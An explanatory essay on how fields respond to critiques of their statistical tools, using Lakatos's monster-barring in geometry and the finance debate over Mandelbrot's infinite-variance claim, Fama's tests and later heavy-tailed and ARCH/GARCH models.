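# How research fields respond when critics call their core statistical tools invalid, from heavy tails in finance to AI benchmarks

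## How can a field respond when its statistical tools are called invalid?

Research fields depend on a small number of standard statistical tools. Economists who study markets measure risk by how widely returns vary. Psychologists score questionnaires, medical researchers test whether a difference between two groups of patients is larger than chance would produce, and developers of artificial intelligence compare their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most people who use such a tool learned it as students and have never had to defend it. Occasionally a critic argues that one of these tools cannot do its job, and that much of the work built on it therefore means little. Such arguments have gone on for decades in finance and psychology, and have also arisen in econometrics, genetics, brain imaging and, most recently, AI. Researchers sometimes gave up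 the tool, but in other cases the textbooks did not change even though the critic became famous.

### Bad use and bad tools

Most complaints about statistics concern misuse. Someone who weighs himself in boots, on a bathroom scale that stands on thick carpet, gets a wrong number, and he can fix this by taking off the boots and moving the scale to a hard floor. A different objection applies if he infers his body fat from his weight. A rower and an office worker of the same height may both weigh 90 kilograms and carry very different amounts of fat, so the inference would be unreliable even with a perfect scale.

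An *invalidating critique* is an argument that a field's standard tool does not support the conclusions researchers routinely draw from it, however carefully they use it. The critique applies to a tool used for a particular purpose, and the same tool may be valid for another. In practice, an invalidating critique is hard to distinguish from a complaint about misuse, and much of the debate is over which of the two is correct. Critics insist that no amount of care would help, while defenders answer that careful researchers already avoid the problem. If the defenders are right, the problem is misuse, and better training will fix it.

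### The statistical ideas

The *mean* is the ordinary average. The *variance* measures how spread out values are by averaging their squared distances from the mean. Five journeys to work of 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 minutes have a mean of 24 and a variance of 8. The square root of the variance, the *standard deviation*, measures the spread in minutes, here about 2.8. Squaring gives extreme values a large effect on the variance. If a blocked road stretches the 28-minute journey to 78 minutes, the mean rises to 34 and the variance to 488, and about four-fifths of that variance comes from the one journey. In finance, the variance of returns is the usual measure of risk.

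The *normal distribution* is a bell-shaped curve in which values cluster around the mean and quickly become rare on either side. The mean and variance determine the whole curve, so an analyst who knows both can calculate the chance of any outcome. About 68 per cent of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, 95 per cent within two and 99.7 per cent within three. A value more than five standard deviations away occurs about once in 1.7 million draws, which for a daily stock exchange figure is roughly once in 7,000 years, given some 250 trading days a year.

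The normal curve owes much of its popularity to the *central limit theorem*. When many independent draws from the same distribution are averaged, the distribution of the average approaches a normal curve as the number of draws grows, for almost any shape of the original distribution. For example, the six results of a single die are equally likely, but the average of fifty dice follows a normal curve very closely. The average also varies less as the sample grows. If a single draw has variance σ², the average of *n* draws has variance σ²/*n*, so a sample four times as large halves the standard deviation of the average. The margins of error in opinion polls and many tests of new drugs rely on this result.

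In its usual form, the theorem requires the draws to be independent and their variance to be finite. Some distributions don't have a finite variance. Extreme values are so common in them that the variance computed from a sample never settles down, however large the sample grows. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot argued in the 1960s that market prices behave this way.

Psychologists have a further difficulty because, unlike prices, the qualities they want to measure, such as intelligence or anxiety, cannot be observed directly. *Reliability* is the consistency of a measurement when repeated. In the classical model, each score is a true score plus random error, and reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the true scores. If test scores have a variance of 100, and error accounts for 20 of it, the reliability is 0.8.

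*Construct validity*, a term psychologists introduced in the 1950s, is the degree to which a test measures the abstract quality its users take it to measure. A test can be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent scores when repeated, and still lack construct validity. If people who arrived in the country last year take an English vocabulary test as a measure of intelligence, they will score much the same a week later, but their scores will mostly reflect how much English they have learned. Researchers can estimate reliability by repeating the test, but construct validity requires an argument about what the scores mean, with evidence from outside the test, which leaves more room for disagreement.

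### Three responses and three checks

A field can respond in three broad ways. In *rejection*, it carries on as before and treats the critique as wrong or irrelevant. In *domestication*, it accepts the critique in a form that lets it keep its main tools and conclusions. In *absorption*, the most far-reaching response, it changes its default tools, narrows what its members may claim and re-examines earlier results. These are working categories, and real cases often mix them, partly because a field includes textbook authors, journal editors, software makers and regulators, who may respond differently.

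Suppose a university has for years used a vocabulary test to rank applicants by intelligence, and a critic points out that the test misjudges people who are new to the language. The admissions office may reply that such applicants are few and change nothing. It may add a sentence to the manual advising "caution" with non-native speakers and keep ranking applicants as before. Or it may adopt a different test, relabel the old scores as vocabulary scores, and reconsider the applicants it rejected.

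Outsiders are most likely to misread a field's response when it adds a cautionary sentence to its manual, because this looks like agreement. Researchers can cite a critic for decades and invite him to give lectures without changing their methods, so it is better to check which methods they use.

One way to check how a field responded is to see whether its default tool changed. The default is the method that introductory textbooks teach, that software uses unless the user changes the settings, and that journals or regulators require. If only a few specialists use a better method, the default has not changed.

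Another check is whether the field now permits only narrower claims, so that reviewers strike out sentences they would have accepted ten years earlier. A caveat in the last paragraph doesn't narrow a paper's claim if the title still makes the old one.

It also matters whether anyone re-examined old results. This takes the most work and does the most damage to reputations, so it is probably the most telling check of whether a field has accepted the critique. If the tool was always invalid, earlier findings that relied on it are also in doubt. Researchers who adopt a new tool but keep every old finding have accepted the critique only for future work.

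If all three answers are clearly yes, the field has absorbed the criticism. If all three are no, the field may have rejected the criticism, or it may have domesticated it only in words. These two cases differ only in whether people in the field concede the point when pressed.

### Counterexamples in geometry

In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, a well-known study of such manoeuvres in mathematics, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) traced the history of a formula that Leonhard Euler proposed around 1750 for polyhedra (solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids). The formula is *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V* is the number of corners, *E* the number of edges and *F* the number of faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

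In 1811 Augustin-Louis Cauchy devised a proof in which he imagined the solid as a hollow shape of thin rubber, cut out one face and stretched the rest flat. He then drew diagonals until every remaining face was a triangle, and took the triangles away one at a time. If the triangles are removed in a suitable order, *V* − *E* + *F* stays the same until only one is left, when it equals 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Counting the face he cut out at the start brings the total back to 2. Lakatos set the story in an imaginary classroom, where pupils named after Greek letters argue the positions of real mathematicians, and he gave the history in footnotes.

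Simon Lhuilier, who had been looking at a friend's collection of crystals, soon described a counterexample, a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it. The pair has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 4 instead of 2. In Lakatos's classroom dialogue, the pupil Delta answers that the nested cubes are "not a polyhedron at all" and calls them a monster. He now defines a polyhedron as a surface, and the nested cubes have two surfaces. Ernest de Jonquières made a similar argument to the French Academy in 1890, saying that the hollow cube was really "a pair of distinct polyhedra" and that one could therefore discard the exception. Lakatos used the term *monster-barring* for saving a claim by redefining its terms to exclude a counterexample.

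Jonquières treated another awkward solid, Johannes Kepler's "urchin", differently. The urchin is a spiky body with twelve five-pointed stars for faces, 12 corners and 30 edges, so the formula gives −6 instead of 2. Jonquières accepted it as a polyhedron but counted the sixty small triangles that form the stars' points as its faces. That gives 90 edges and 32 corners, and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Lakatos called this way of turning a counterexample into a supporting case *monster-adjustment*. He noted that Louis Poinsot seems to have done this to his own counterexamples. Poinsot reported in 1809 that some star-shaped solids break the formula, and in 1858 declared that it holds for them too, without openly taking back his earlier result.

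Both counts of the urchin are arithmetically correct. The pupil Alpha is willing to accept both, but he asks why anyone should accept only the one that fits the formula. That seems the right question to ask about any reinterpretation, in statistics as well as geometry.

Some mathematicians restricted the formula to convex solids, those without dents or holes. Lakatos thought this was an improvement, but objected that it excludes many solids that obey the formula and does not explain why the others fail. He preferred to go back to the proof and find the step that fails. The hollow cube, with one face cut out, cannot be stretched flat, so the theorem should cover only solids that can, and the failed assumption becomes a stated condition. Monster-barring corresponds roughly to rejection, and monster-adjustment to domestication. The repaired theorem is the closest example here to absorption,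 because the claim is narrower and everyone can see why.

Aberdein (2019), in *Mathematical Monsters*, warns that Lakatos was loose with the historical record even in his footnotes, so Lakatos's book is safer to use as a catalogue of moves than as a history. Aberdein also thinks that reinterpretation may well be the best remedy when the supposed monster comes from a misreading. Reinterpretation does harm when the monster was a symptom of a deeper problem, because it delays the search for that problem.

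Sociologists later took up this vocabulary and applied it to other sciences. David Bloor started with mathematics in his 1978 paper *Polyhedra and the Abominations of Leviticus*, where he asked why people choose one response to an anomaly over another. He proposed that small groups under outside threat tend to expel anomalies, that large, stable institutions tend to accommodate them, and that competitive settings reward people who rebuild the theory. According to Aberdein, the philosopher John Worrall objected that mathematicians with the same schooling in the same years had worked in strikingly different ways.

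Finance offers close parallels. Donald MacKenzie's history of finance theory, *An Engine, Not a Camera*, has a chapter called "Tests, Anomalies, and Monsters". In *The Scottish Verdict*, a review of that book, Healy (2006) describes how defenders of the efficient market hypothesis responded when researchers found lasting patterns in share prices that seemed to contradict it. The hypothesis holds, roughly, that prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can reliably beat the market. Its defenders blamed the model used to calculate normal returns. With a better model, the excess returns might turn out not to be excessive. This response resembles the recount in the urchin example, although here the recount could also be correct.

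### Reception and truth

A field may be right to reject a critique. According to Healy, Bloor's school of sociology held that a social account of why scientists accepted or rejected a theory need not take a position on whether the theory is true. That rule is sensible for explaining how a field received a critique, but someone who wants to know whether thirty years of published results are still valid also needs to determine separately whether the critique is correct.

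The polyhedra show how the same move can be fair in one case and evasive in another. One of the pupils offers a cylinder as a counterexample, since it has three faces, two edges and no corners, which gives 1. Another pupil calls it a joke, with some justification, because Adrien-Marie Legendre's 1794 textbook had already defined a polyhedron as a solid bounded by flat faces, and the side of a cylinder is curved. The hollow cube satisfies Legendre's definition, so Jonquières needed a new one to exclude it.

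Every statistical model is wrong somewhere, so a field should usually judge a criticism by whether the error is large enough to affect the decisions that rely on the model. A normal curve fitted to adult heights gives a tiny probability to heights below zero, but a clothing manufacturer can safely ignore this error in the tail because its decisions depend on the middle of the curve. An insurer against rare catastrophes loses money in the tail, so a misfit there that looks just as small on a graph could ruin the company.

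## What did Mandelbrot claim, and which tools did it threaten?

Around 1960, economists usually assumed that prices in speculative markets follow a random walk. In this model, each price change is independent of earlier ones, so past prices don't help predict the next move, and the changes follow a normal curve. The French mathematician Louis Bachelier worked out the model in his 1900 doctoral thesis. Few economists noticed, and the physicist M. F. M. Osborne derived it again in 1959.

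The case for the normal curve came from the central limit theorem. A day's price change is the sum of many small changes from one transaction to the next. If these small changes are independent and have a finite variance, their sum should be close to normal, and so should the change over a week or a month. The variance then grows in proportion to time, so a five-day trading week has five times the variance of one day and about 2.2 times the standard deviation. Researchers usually measure changes in the logarithm of the price, because these add up exactly from day to day and are close to percentage changes for moves under about 15 per cent.

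Finance was coming to rely heavily on variance in these years. In the 1950s Harry Markowitz had proposed that investors look for the portfolio with the highest expected return for a given variance. This rule explains why investors benefit from spreading their money over many shares. Economists also relied on *least squares* regression, which fits a line to data by minimizing the sum of the squared errors, and they judged the result by its standard error, the estimated margin of uncertainty.

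The evidence that price changes follow a normal curve was weaker than the curve's popularity suggested. Eugene Fama (1963), in *Mandelbrot and the Stable Paretian Hypothesis*, cited Maurice Kendall, who had found weekly changes in British shares and Chicago wheat "approximately" normal, and Arnold Moore, who reported much the same for New York shares. Both men's data contained more very large changes than a normal curve predicts, and Kendall dropped some of the largest from one series before running further tests. Economists had known about this poor fit since at least 1915.

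### Cotton prices

Benoit Mandelbrot's work on incomes led him to study prices. Incomes have a heavy tail because a few people earn vastly more than the rest. *Mandelbrot, Fama and the Emergence of Econophysics* (Salazar, 2016) quotes his later account of a visit to Harvard in 1961. He was about to give a seminar when he saw a diagram on his host Hendrik Houthakker's blackboard that was almost identical to one he planned to draw. The diagram showed cotton prices, which Houthakker had given up trying to model, and he challenged Mandelbrot to do better.

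Mandelbrot (1963), in *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices*, used three main sets of cotton prices: daily closing prices in New York for 1900–1905, a daily index from Houthakker for 1944–58, and New York prices on the fifteenth of each month from 1880 to 1940. He first computed the average squared daily change, which is almost the same as the variance when the mean change is near zero, and recomputed it as he added more days. If the variance were finite, this figure should settle, but it was still jumping after about 1,300 days.

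One common remedy was to find a cause for each large price change, remove those changes and model the rest. Mandelbrot objected that there was no visible gap between the "outliers" and the other changes, so any cutoff was arbitrary. Another remedy was to mix two normal curves, one of them very wide and accounting for few of the changes. He thought a good fit would need more and more such curves, and proposed a single distribution with a power-law tail instead.

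In such a tail, the chance of a change larger than *x* is roughly a constant times *x* to the power of minus alpha, where alpha is the *tail exponent*. If alpha is 1.7, that chance falls by a factor of about 3.2 when *x* doubles. Under a normal curve, it falls by a factor of about 700 when *x* doubles from two standard deviations to four.

Power laws are easy to spot when the chance is plotted against *x* with logarithmic scales on both axes. The tail becomes a straight line with slope minus alpha, while a normal curve bends downwards ever more steeply. Mandelbrot plotted rises and falls separately for each series, making six graphs, and drew a theoretical curve with alpha at 1.7 beside them. He advised readers to trace that curve on a transparency and slide it sideways over the data. It fitted all six closely, apart from a slight discrepancy in the falls of 1944–58. Because the fit was judged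 by eye, the estimate of 1.7 has no margin of error.

### The argument from addition

Mandelbrot also had a mathematical argument. A month's price change is the sum of its daily changes, and the sum of two independent normal variables is again normal. In the 1920s Paul Lévy had described a family of distributions with this property, now known as *stable distributions*. Adding independent draws from a stable distribution gives a distribution of the same shape, apart from location and scale. Each stable distribution has an alpha between 0 and 2. The normal distribution has an alpha of 2, and all the others have power-law tails and infinite variance.

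Stable distributions are also the only shapes that sums of many independent draws from one distribution can settle into. If daily cotton price changes had a finite variance, their monthly sums should be closer to the normal curve. But the monthly graph had the same shape as the daily ones, only shifted sideways. On a logarithmic scale, that shift means the monthly changes were larger by a constant factor. Mandelbrot inferred that the monthly changes followed a stable distribution with alpha below 2, and that the daily changes must have matching tails. He said he was "frankly astonished" by how well the model predicted the monthly changes.

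The inference has gaps. A month contains only about twenty trading days, and when the daily tails are heavy, a sum of twenty changes can look far from normal even if the variance is finite. The comparison of scales was also messier than the graphs show. Mandelbrot called the results from the daily series of around 1950 absurd and attributed them to government price supports. He replaced that series with the one from around 1900, which he had picked "haphazardly but not actually at random", and the results became reasonable.

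Mandelbrot knew that independence was the weakest assumption. Houthakker had noticed that very large price changes "come in bunches", and Mandelbrot agreed in his last section that large changes tend to follow large changes, in either direction. He sketched a model in which tomorrow's change, given today's, has a tail exponent of 2 × alpha + 1. With alpha at 1.7, the exponent is 4.4, so the variance of tomorrow's change is finite once today's is known, although the variance over the whole history remains infinite. Later models with a finite variance also started from this bunching.

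Mandelbrot claimed less than his reputation suggests. He presented evidence only for cotton, though he said the theory also fitted wheat, nineteenth-century railway shares and some interest rates. He accepted that many economic series have far fewer outliers and that the normal curve fits them well.

### What infinite variance does

Any finite list of price changes has a finite variance, so the claim of infinite variance is about what happens as the list grows. With alpha at 1.7, doubling the size of a change multiplies its square by 4 but makes it only 3.2 times as rare. In the long run, changes of 20 to 40 per cent therefore add more to the variance than changes of 10 to 20 per cent, and each further doubling adds more again, so the variance grows without limit. The mean is finite because doubling the size of a change doubles its contribution to the mean but makes it less than half as likely.

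The tail exponent determines how fast the sample variance grows with more data. If a variable has tail exponent alpha, its square has tail exponent alpha/2, which here is 0.85. The sum of *n* of these squares grows as *n* to the power 1/0.85, or about 1.18. Dividing by *n* to get an average leaves *n* to the power 0.18. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the typical sample variance about 2.25 times, whereas under a normal curve it would stay the same. The sample variance drifts down for long stretches and then leaps when a very large change arrives, so two researchers who study the same market over different years can get very different variances without either making a mistake.

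Diversification also works less well. If an investor divides her money equally among *n* independent holdings with equally risky returns, her risk can be measured by the width of the range that contains the middle half of outcomes, since variance is no use here. Compared with a single holding, this width shrinks as *n* to the power (1/alpha − 1). With 100 holdings, it is 10 per cent of the original width in the normal case and about 15 per cent when alpha is 1.7. She would then need almost 270 holdings to reduce it to 10 per cent. If alpha were 1, spreading her money would not help at all. The same arithmetic applies to sample averages. Halving the error of an average takes more than five times as much data when alpha is 1.7, compared with four times in the normal case.

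Under a stable distribution with alpha below 2, a large price change also tends to come from a few large moves. If prices fall by a quarter in a month, most of the fall probably happened on one or two days, whereas under the normal curve it would consist of many moderately bad days. An investor who has told her broker to sell after a 5 per cent drop may find that the loss went from 3 to 12 per cent with hardly any trades in between. Mandelbrot used this point against Sidney Alexander, who had reported profits from buying after a 5 per cent rise and selling after a 5 per cent fall. Alexander had only daily closing prices and assumed that a trader could always deal at exactly 5 per cent. If prices jump, the trader buys higher and sells lower than Alexander assumed, and the profits may not exist.

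### Which tools fail and which survive

The sample standard deviation fails first, because it has no fixed quantity to estimate. Markowitz's method, which chooses the portfolio with the best return for a given variance, fails too. If every share has infinite variance, so does every ordinary portfolio, and the method cannot rank them. Fox notes in *Benoit Mandelbrot and finance* that finance scholars were just learning Markowitz's approach when they met this objection.

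Heavy tails do less damage to least squares than critics and defenders tended to suggest. When the errors have an alpha between 1 and 2, the fitted line is still right on average and approaches the true line as data accumulate. But the ordinary standard error is calculated from the variance of the errors, which is infinite in this case, so the usual confidence intervals and significance tests are no longer justified. Other methods also estimate the line more precisely from the same data.

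Mandelbrot also criticized spectral analysis, which splits a series into cycles and requires finite variance, and kurtosis, a common index of how heavy the tails are. He aimed the criticism of kurtosis at Paul Cootner, an MIT economist who believed that well-informed traders push prices back whenever they stray too far. Cootner's evidence was that kurtosis was much lower for fourteen-week price changes than for one-week changes. But under a stable distribution with alpha below 2, a sample's kurtosis rises roughly in proportion to the number of observations. Cootner had about 250 one-week changes and only 18 fourteen-week changes, so he should have expected a lower figure for the longer period whether or not his theory was correct.

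Many other tools still work under Mandelbrot's hypothesis. The mean exists as long as alpha is above 1, and so does the *mean absolute deviation*, the average distance from the mean. Ranges between percentiles are well defined for any alpha. Researchers can minimise the sum of absolute errors instead of using least squares, and economists already had a method for this in 1959. The random walk model is also compatible with the hypothesis, because it requires price changes to be independent but not to follow a particular distribution. In *Portfolio Analysis in a Stable Paretian Market* (1965), Fama rebuilt portfolio theory without variance and worked out when diversification still reduces risk.

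### Fama's thirty shares

Fama tested Mandelbrot's claim on shares for his doctorate at Chicago. He summarized the results in 1963 and published them in full in *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices* (Fama, 1965). He used the thirty companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, with roughly 1,200 to 1,700 daily changes for each, mostly from late 1957 to September 1962. He chose these large, established firms because those were the data he had, and noted that they were probably steadier than most, which made this a hard test for Mandelbrot's claim.

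He began by counting extreme days. Under a normal curve, he would have expected between two and three changes of more than four standard deviations across all thirty shares, but he found 120. Changes of more than five standard deviations, which should almost never happen under a normal curve, occurred about once every three or four years for a typical share. AT&T's shares fell by about ten standard deviations in one day.

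Fama then tested two explanations for the heavy tails that would have preserved the normal curve. The first was that weekends produced them, since three days of news reach the market between Friday's close and Monday's. If so, the variance over weekends and holidays should have been almost three times that of ordinary days, but it was only 22 per cent higher, and the tails looked the same when he separated the two groups. The second was that the mean shifted over time, but the tails did not change when he split the data for five shares into periods with different trends. He did not test whether the variance rises and falls over time, which was the more serious rival explanation, given what Houthakker had said about bunching.

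Fama used several methods to estimate alpha because none was good. When alpha is near 2, the slope that reveals it on a logarithmic graph appears only far out in the tail. With 1,500 observations and an alpha of 1.8, only the largest one or two changes on each side would show it. Fama therefore judged by eye where each share's graph began to depart from the normal curve, which he admitted was subjective. On average, this put alpha between 1.87 and 1.94. The second method compared the spread of price changes over four, nine and sixteen days with the spread over one day. The ratios should be 2, 3 and 4 under a normal curve, and about 2.3, 3.6 and 5.1 if alpha is 1.7. The average estimate was 1.93. The third method used the growth of the sample variance and gave an average of 1.73, but its estimates for American Tobacco alone ranged from 0.46 to 18.54, depending on the dates he chose.

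Fama overstated the case for Mandelbrot when he called the estimates "consistently less than 2" and judged the evidence conclusive. His second method, which he considered much more precise than the third, gave estimates above 2 for nine of the thirty shares, and no stable distribution can have a value above 2. His counts of extreme days rule out the normal curve, but they cannot distinguish an infinite variance from a finite one with heavy tails.

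The exact value of alpha also matters a lot in practice. At an alpha of 1.93, a hundredfold increase in data raises the typical sample variance by about 18 per cent, and spreading money across 100 independent holdings cuts risk to about 11 per cent of that of a single holding. An investor could accept those figures, although the sudden jumps in the sample variance would still be a problem for her.

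Fama's most useful argument holds even if variances are finite. He conceded that some other heavy-tailed distribution with a finite variance might fit the data, but replied that most of the practical advice would be the same. In his samples, very large changes moved the standard deviation far more than the mean absolute deviation, which is a reason to use the mean absolute deviation in either case.

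In 1963 Fama wrote that if Mandelbrot was right, the value of much past research on speculative prices "may be doubtful", because it had used tools that assume a finite variance. But he also thought the theory's greatest weakness was that stable distributions were hard to work with. Apart from three special cases, nobody had an explicit formula for their probability densities, so nobody could say how far an estimate of alpha was likely to be from the true value. He called for "more adequate statistical tools" and suggested simulating random draws on a computer to learn how the estimates behave.

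### Cootner's reply

Cootner answered in 1964, in a short introduction to Mandelbrot's paper for *The Random Character of Stock Market Prices*, a collection he edited. He compared Mandelbrot to Churchill, who had promised "blood, sweat, toil and tears". Cootner wrote that if Mandelbrot was right, "almost all of our statistical tools are obsolete" and nearly all past econometric work was meaningless. In the passage Salazar quotes, Cootner wanted "some assurance that all our work is truly useless" before sending centuries of work "to the ash pile".

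Some of this caution was reasonable. The published case rested on one commodity and graphs fitted by eye, and a researcher who gave up least squares in 1964 would have had few worked-out methods to replace it. Cootner accepted that the old tools would fail if the variance were infinite, but he wanted better evidence that it was.

But Cootner set the wrong standard by asking for proof that all earlier econometric work was useless. Mandelbrot had not claimed this, and he had explicitly exempted series with few outliers. A tool can be unfit for one purpose without every result that relied on it being false, so no critic could have supplied such proof, and the field did not need it to start checking. Cootner also put the whole burden of proof on the critic, although the users of variance had never shown that it was finite and had known for decades that the normal curve did not fit. Economists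 could have checked earlier work one study at a time, by refitting an old regression with absolute errors instead of squared ones and seeing whether the conclusion changed.

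## Why did finance accept heavy tails but keep variance?

Mandelbrot's welcome in economics did not last long. He was a visiting professor at Harvard in 1962–63, and later remembered the economists as receptive, "but with an ominous cloud". Fox says the cloud was their growing frustration at how hard it was to work with infinite variance. In a 1970 survey, Fama still held that stable distributions with infinite variance fitted daily returns better than the normal curve did, citing supporting work by Marshall Blume on shares and Richard Roll on Treasury bills. But in a passage Salazar quotes, Fama wrote that economists were "reluctant" to accept this, mainly because they had many techniques for normal variables and few for the alternatives. In 1973 the MIT economist Paul Samuelson advised theorists to assume a finite variance only "as a temporary loan and with some reservation".

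At the start of the 1970s, economists kept variance largely because it was convenient. Over the next fifteen years, they also found evidence in its favour and built models with both heavy tails and finite variance.

### Heavy tails from normal parts

Robert Officer (1972) took the comparison that had persuaded Mandelbrot about cotton and repeated it on shares. Under Mandelbrot's model, sums of daily returns should have tails as heavy as those of the daily returns themselves. Officer found that the tails became thinner as he summed over more days, although the sums were still not normal, and that the sample standard deviation was well behaved. A heavy-tailed distribution with a finite variance would produce this pattern, because its sums slowly approach a normal distribution under the central limit theorem. In *Scaling in financial prices*, Mandelbrot (2001) accepted that Officer's result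 contradicted his own 1963 model and that later researchers had repeatedly confirmed the result.

Peter Clark (1973) proposed that heavy tails arise because prices follow a normal random walk that takes many small steps on busy trading days and few on quiet ones. If nine days in ten are quiet, with a variance of 0.5, and the tenth is busy, with a variance of 5.5, the average variance is 1. *Kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by the square of the variance, is 3 for any normal curve but 9.75 for this mixture. Mandelbrot had objected in 1963 that such mixtures would need more and more curves to fit the data. Clark avoided this by letting the rate of steps vary continuously, with a lognormal distribution, and by tying it to trading volume, which can be observed. He tested the model on cotton futures.

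Mandelbrot published a comment on Clark's paper in the same issue of *Econometrica*. He and Howard Taylor had shown in 1967 that a stable process can also be described as a normal random walk on a clock that runs unevenly, so he and Clark disagreed only about how uneven the clock was. In 2001 he still complained that models like Clark's had become complicated while leaving successive price changes independent. The objection is fair, because busy days cluster together in real markets.

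Robert Blattberg and Nicholas Gonedes (1974) compared the stable distribution with the *Student distribution*, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails whose exponent can be any positive number. Its variance is finite when the exponent is above 2. The Student distribution fitted daily returns on the shares in the Dow Jones average better. It was also consistent with Officer's finding, because sums of Student draws with a finite variance approach the normal curve. But *Further Results on Asymmetric Stable Distributions of Stock Price Changes* (1976) still reported that daily returns belonged to the stable family and called risk estimates based on standard deviations useless.

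Robert Merton (1976) kept the normal random walk and added occasional jumps, as James Press had proposed in 1967. The jumps arrive at random times, and their sizes follow a normal curve. If ordinary daily changes have a standard deviation of 1 per cent, and a jump with a standard deviation of 5 per cent arrives once in 100 days on average, the variance rises only from 1 to 1.25, but the kurtosis rises from 3 to 15. For changes over a month of twenty trading days, the kurtosis is only 3.6. De Bruin and Walter point out in *Research habits in financial modelling* that Merton had made wild behaviour out of mild ingredients. He needed the jumps to price options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell at a fixed price. The Black–Scholes formula of 1973 assumed that prices move without jumps, so that a trader could cancel an option's risk by continually adjusting a holding of the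 share.

### ARCH, worked through

None of these models explained why large changes come in bunches, as Houthakker had noticed in 1961. Robert Engle (1982) built a model around this fact and first applied it to British inflation. He called it *ARCH*, for autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, which means roughly that the variance changes over time depending on recent values.

In the simplest version, ARCH(1), each day's price change is a standard normal shock multiplied by that day's standard deviation. The day's variance, *h*, depends on the previous day's change:

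*h* = *c* + *a* × (yesterday's change)²

Let *c* and *a* both be 0.5, and measure changes in per cent. After a day with no price change, *h* is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.7 per cent. After a 4 per cent fall, *h* is 0.5 + 0.5 × 16 = 8.5, and the standard deviation is 2.9 per cent. A large move in either direction makes another more likely, but the model does not predict its direction.

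The long-run variance, *v*, must satisfy *v* = *c* + *av*, so it equals *c*/(1 − *a*), which here is 1. It is finite whenever *a* is below 1. To find the kurtosis, let *m* be the long-run average of the fourth power of the changes. The average fourth power of a standard normal shock is 3, so *m* is three times the average of *h*². Squaring the formula for *h* and averaging gives

*m* = 3(*c*² + 2*acv* + *a*²*m*).

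Solving for *m* and dividing by *v*² gives a kurtosis of 3(1 − *a*²)/(1 − 3*a*²). At *a* = 0.5 this is 3 × 0.75/0.25 = 9, three times the kurtosis of a normal distribution, even though every shock is normally distributed and the overall variance is 1.

The formula breaks down when *a* reaches about 0.58, because the average fourth power is then infinite. The model itself has a power-law tail, and its exponent is the alpha at which the average of (√*a* × |shock|) to the power alpha equals 1. The exponent is about 4.7 when *a* is 0.5 and 3 when *a* is 0.73. If *a* is 1 or somewhat more, the variance over the whole history is infinite, although tomorrow's variance is always finite. The model that Mandelbrot sketched at the end of his 1963 paper has the same property. Engle's framework therefore allows infinite variance, and deciding whether the variance is infinite requires estimating *a*.

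One past day is too few for most markets, and a model with many past days has many coefficients to estimate. Tim Bollerslev (1986) solved this with *GARCH*, or generalized ARCH, which adds a fraction *b* of yesterday's variance to the formula. With *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0.85, a shock's effect on the variance takes about thirteen trading days to fall by half, but the kurtosis is only 3.8. De Bruin and Walter report that ARCH and GARCH models tended to imply a kurtosis far below what researchers measured in real returns. Part of that gap may come from the measurement, because a sample's kurtosis means little if the true fourth moment is infinite, but researchers also found that they needed heavier-tailed shocks. In 1987, Bollerslev replaced the normal shocks with shocks from a Student distribution.

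These models appealed to economists partly because familiar methods still worked. Dividing each return by that day's estimated standard deviation gives a series much closer to the normal curve. Least squares still gives the right line on average, and the standard errors need only a correction. Portfolio theory still works if the investor uses today's variance in place of a constant one. ARCH could also forecast how turbulent tomorrow would be, which the stable model with independent changes could not. Because it forecasts only the size of the next move, it doesn't conflict with the efficient market hypothesis. Dufour, Kurz-Kim and Palm (2010), in their *Editorial introduction* to a journal issue honouring Mandelbrot, called ARCH "without doubt" the leading model of financial volatility.

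### Is the variance finite?

A model's convenience is not evidence that it is true, and researchers in the 1970s had limited data. Later researchers had far more observations, along with methods that use only the tail. The most common method, which Bruce Hill published in 1975, estimates alpha from the largest changes in a sample. With 10,000 daily returns, a researcher might take the 100 largest losses, divide each by the 101st largest, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The estimate of alpha is 1 divided by that average, so an average of 0.33 gives an alpha of about 3. The result depends on how many losses the researcher includes, and there is no agreed rule for choosing that number.

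The physicists Parameswaran Gopikrishnan, Eugene Stanley and colleagues (1998) extracted 40 million price changes from a record of every trade on three American stock markets in 1994 and 1995. They found a power-law tail with an exponent of about 3. At that value, a change twice as large is eight times as rare, compared with 3.2 times under Mandelbrot's 1.7. Farmer and Geanakoplos (2004) reviewed many such studies in *Power laws in finance and their implications for economic theory*. They gave a typical range of 1.5 to 5 for the exponent and noted that most work after Mandelbrot's and Fama's put it above 2. They thought some of the variation between assets was probably real.

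Fama's alpha estimates of around 1.9 are compatible with these results. He was fitting a stable distribution, which cannot have an alpha above 2, and most of his data lay near the centre of the curve. Mandelbrot criticised some physicists in the 1990s for similarly fitting the centre. They reported values of 1.3 to 1.4 and then had to explain why the tails did not match.

With an alpha of 3, returns have a finite variance but an infinite fourth moment, because moments exist only up to the tail exponent. Mico Loretan and Peter Phillips (1994) reached this conclusion for shares and exchange rates. The usual formula for the margin of error of a sample variance requires a finite fourth moment, and so do many tests for bunching that use squared returns. If returns are independent and alpha is 3, the error in the sample variance shrinks as *n* to the power −1/3 instead of −1/2, so halving it takes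 eight times as much data instead of the usual four. Bunching increases the error further.

Two distributions with the same variance can also carry very different risks. Farmer and Geanakoplos compared a normal curve with a Student distribution whose alpha is 3, giving both a standard deviation of 3 per cent. Once in 100 days, a trader should expect a daily change of more than 7.0 per cent under the normal curve and more than 7.8 per cent under the Student distribution. Once in 10,000 days, or about forty years, the change to expect exceeds 11 per cent under the normal curve and 38.5 per cent under the Student distribution. Even when the variance is finite, an analyst who knows only the variance knows little about the worst days.

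Some economists doubt that the tails follow a power law. Blake LeBaron fitted a model without one to about a century of daily Dow Jones average prices, roughly 30,000 observations, and the model produced tails that looked like a power law. Farmer and Geanakoplos replied that he had to choose very special parameters, including one set to 0.999, when a value of 1 would give the model a true power law. They conceded that the usual evidence, a straight line on a logarithmic graph, is subjective, and that the more formal tests assume independent returns. The dispute does not support infinite variance, because LeBaron's alternative has lighter tails than a power law.

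The finding applies to the returns of widely traded assets. For catastrophic losses, Chen and Wang (2024) warn in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that assuming even a finite mean may not be harmless.

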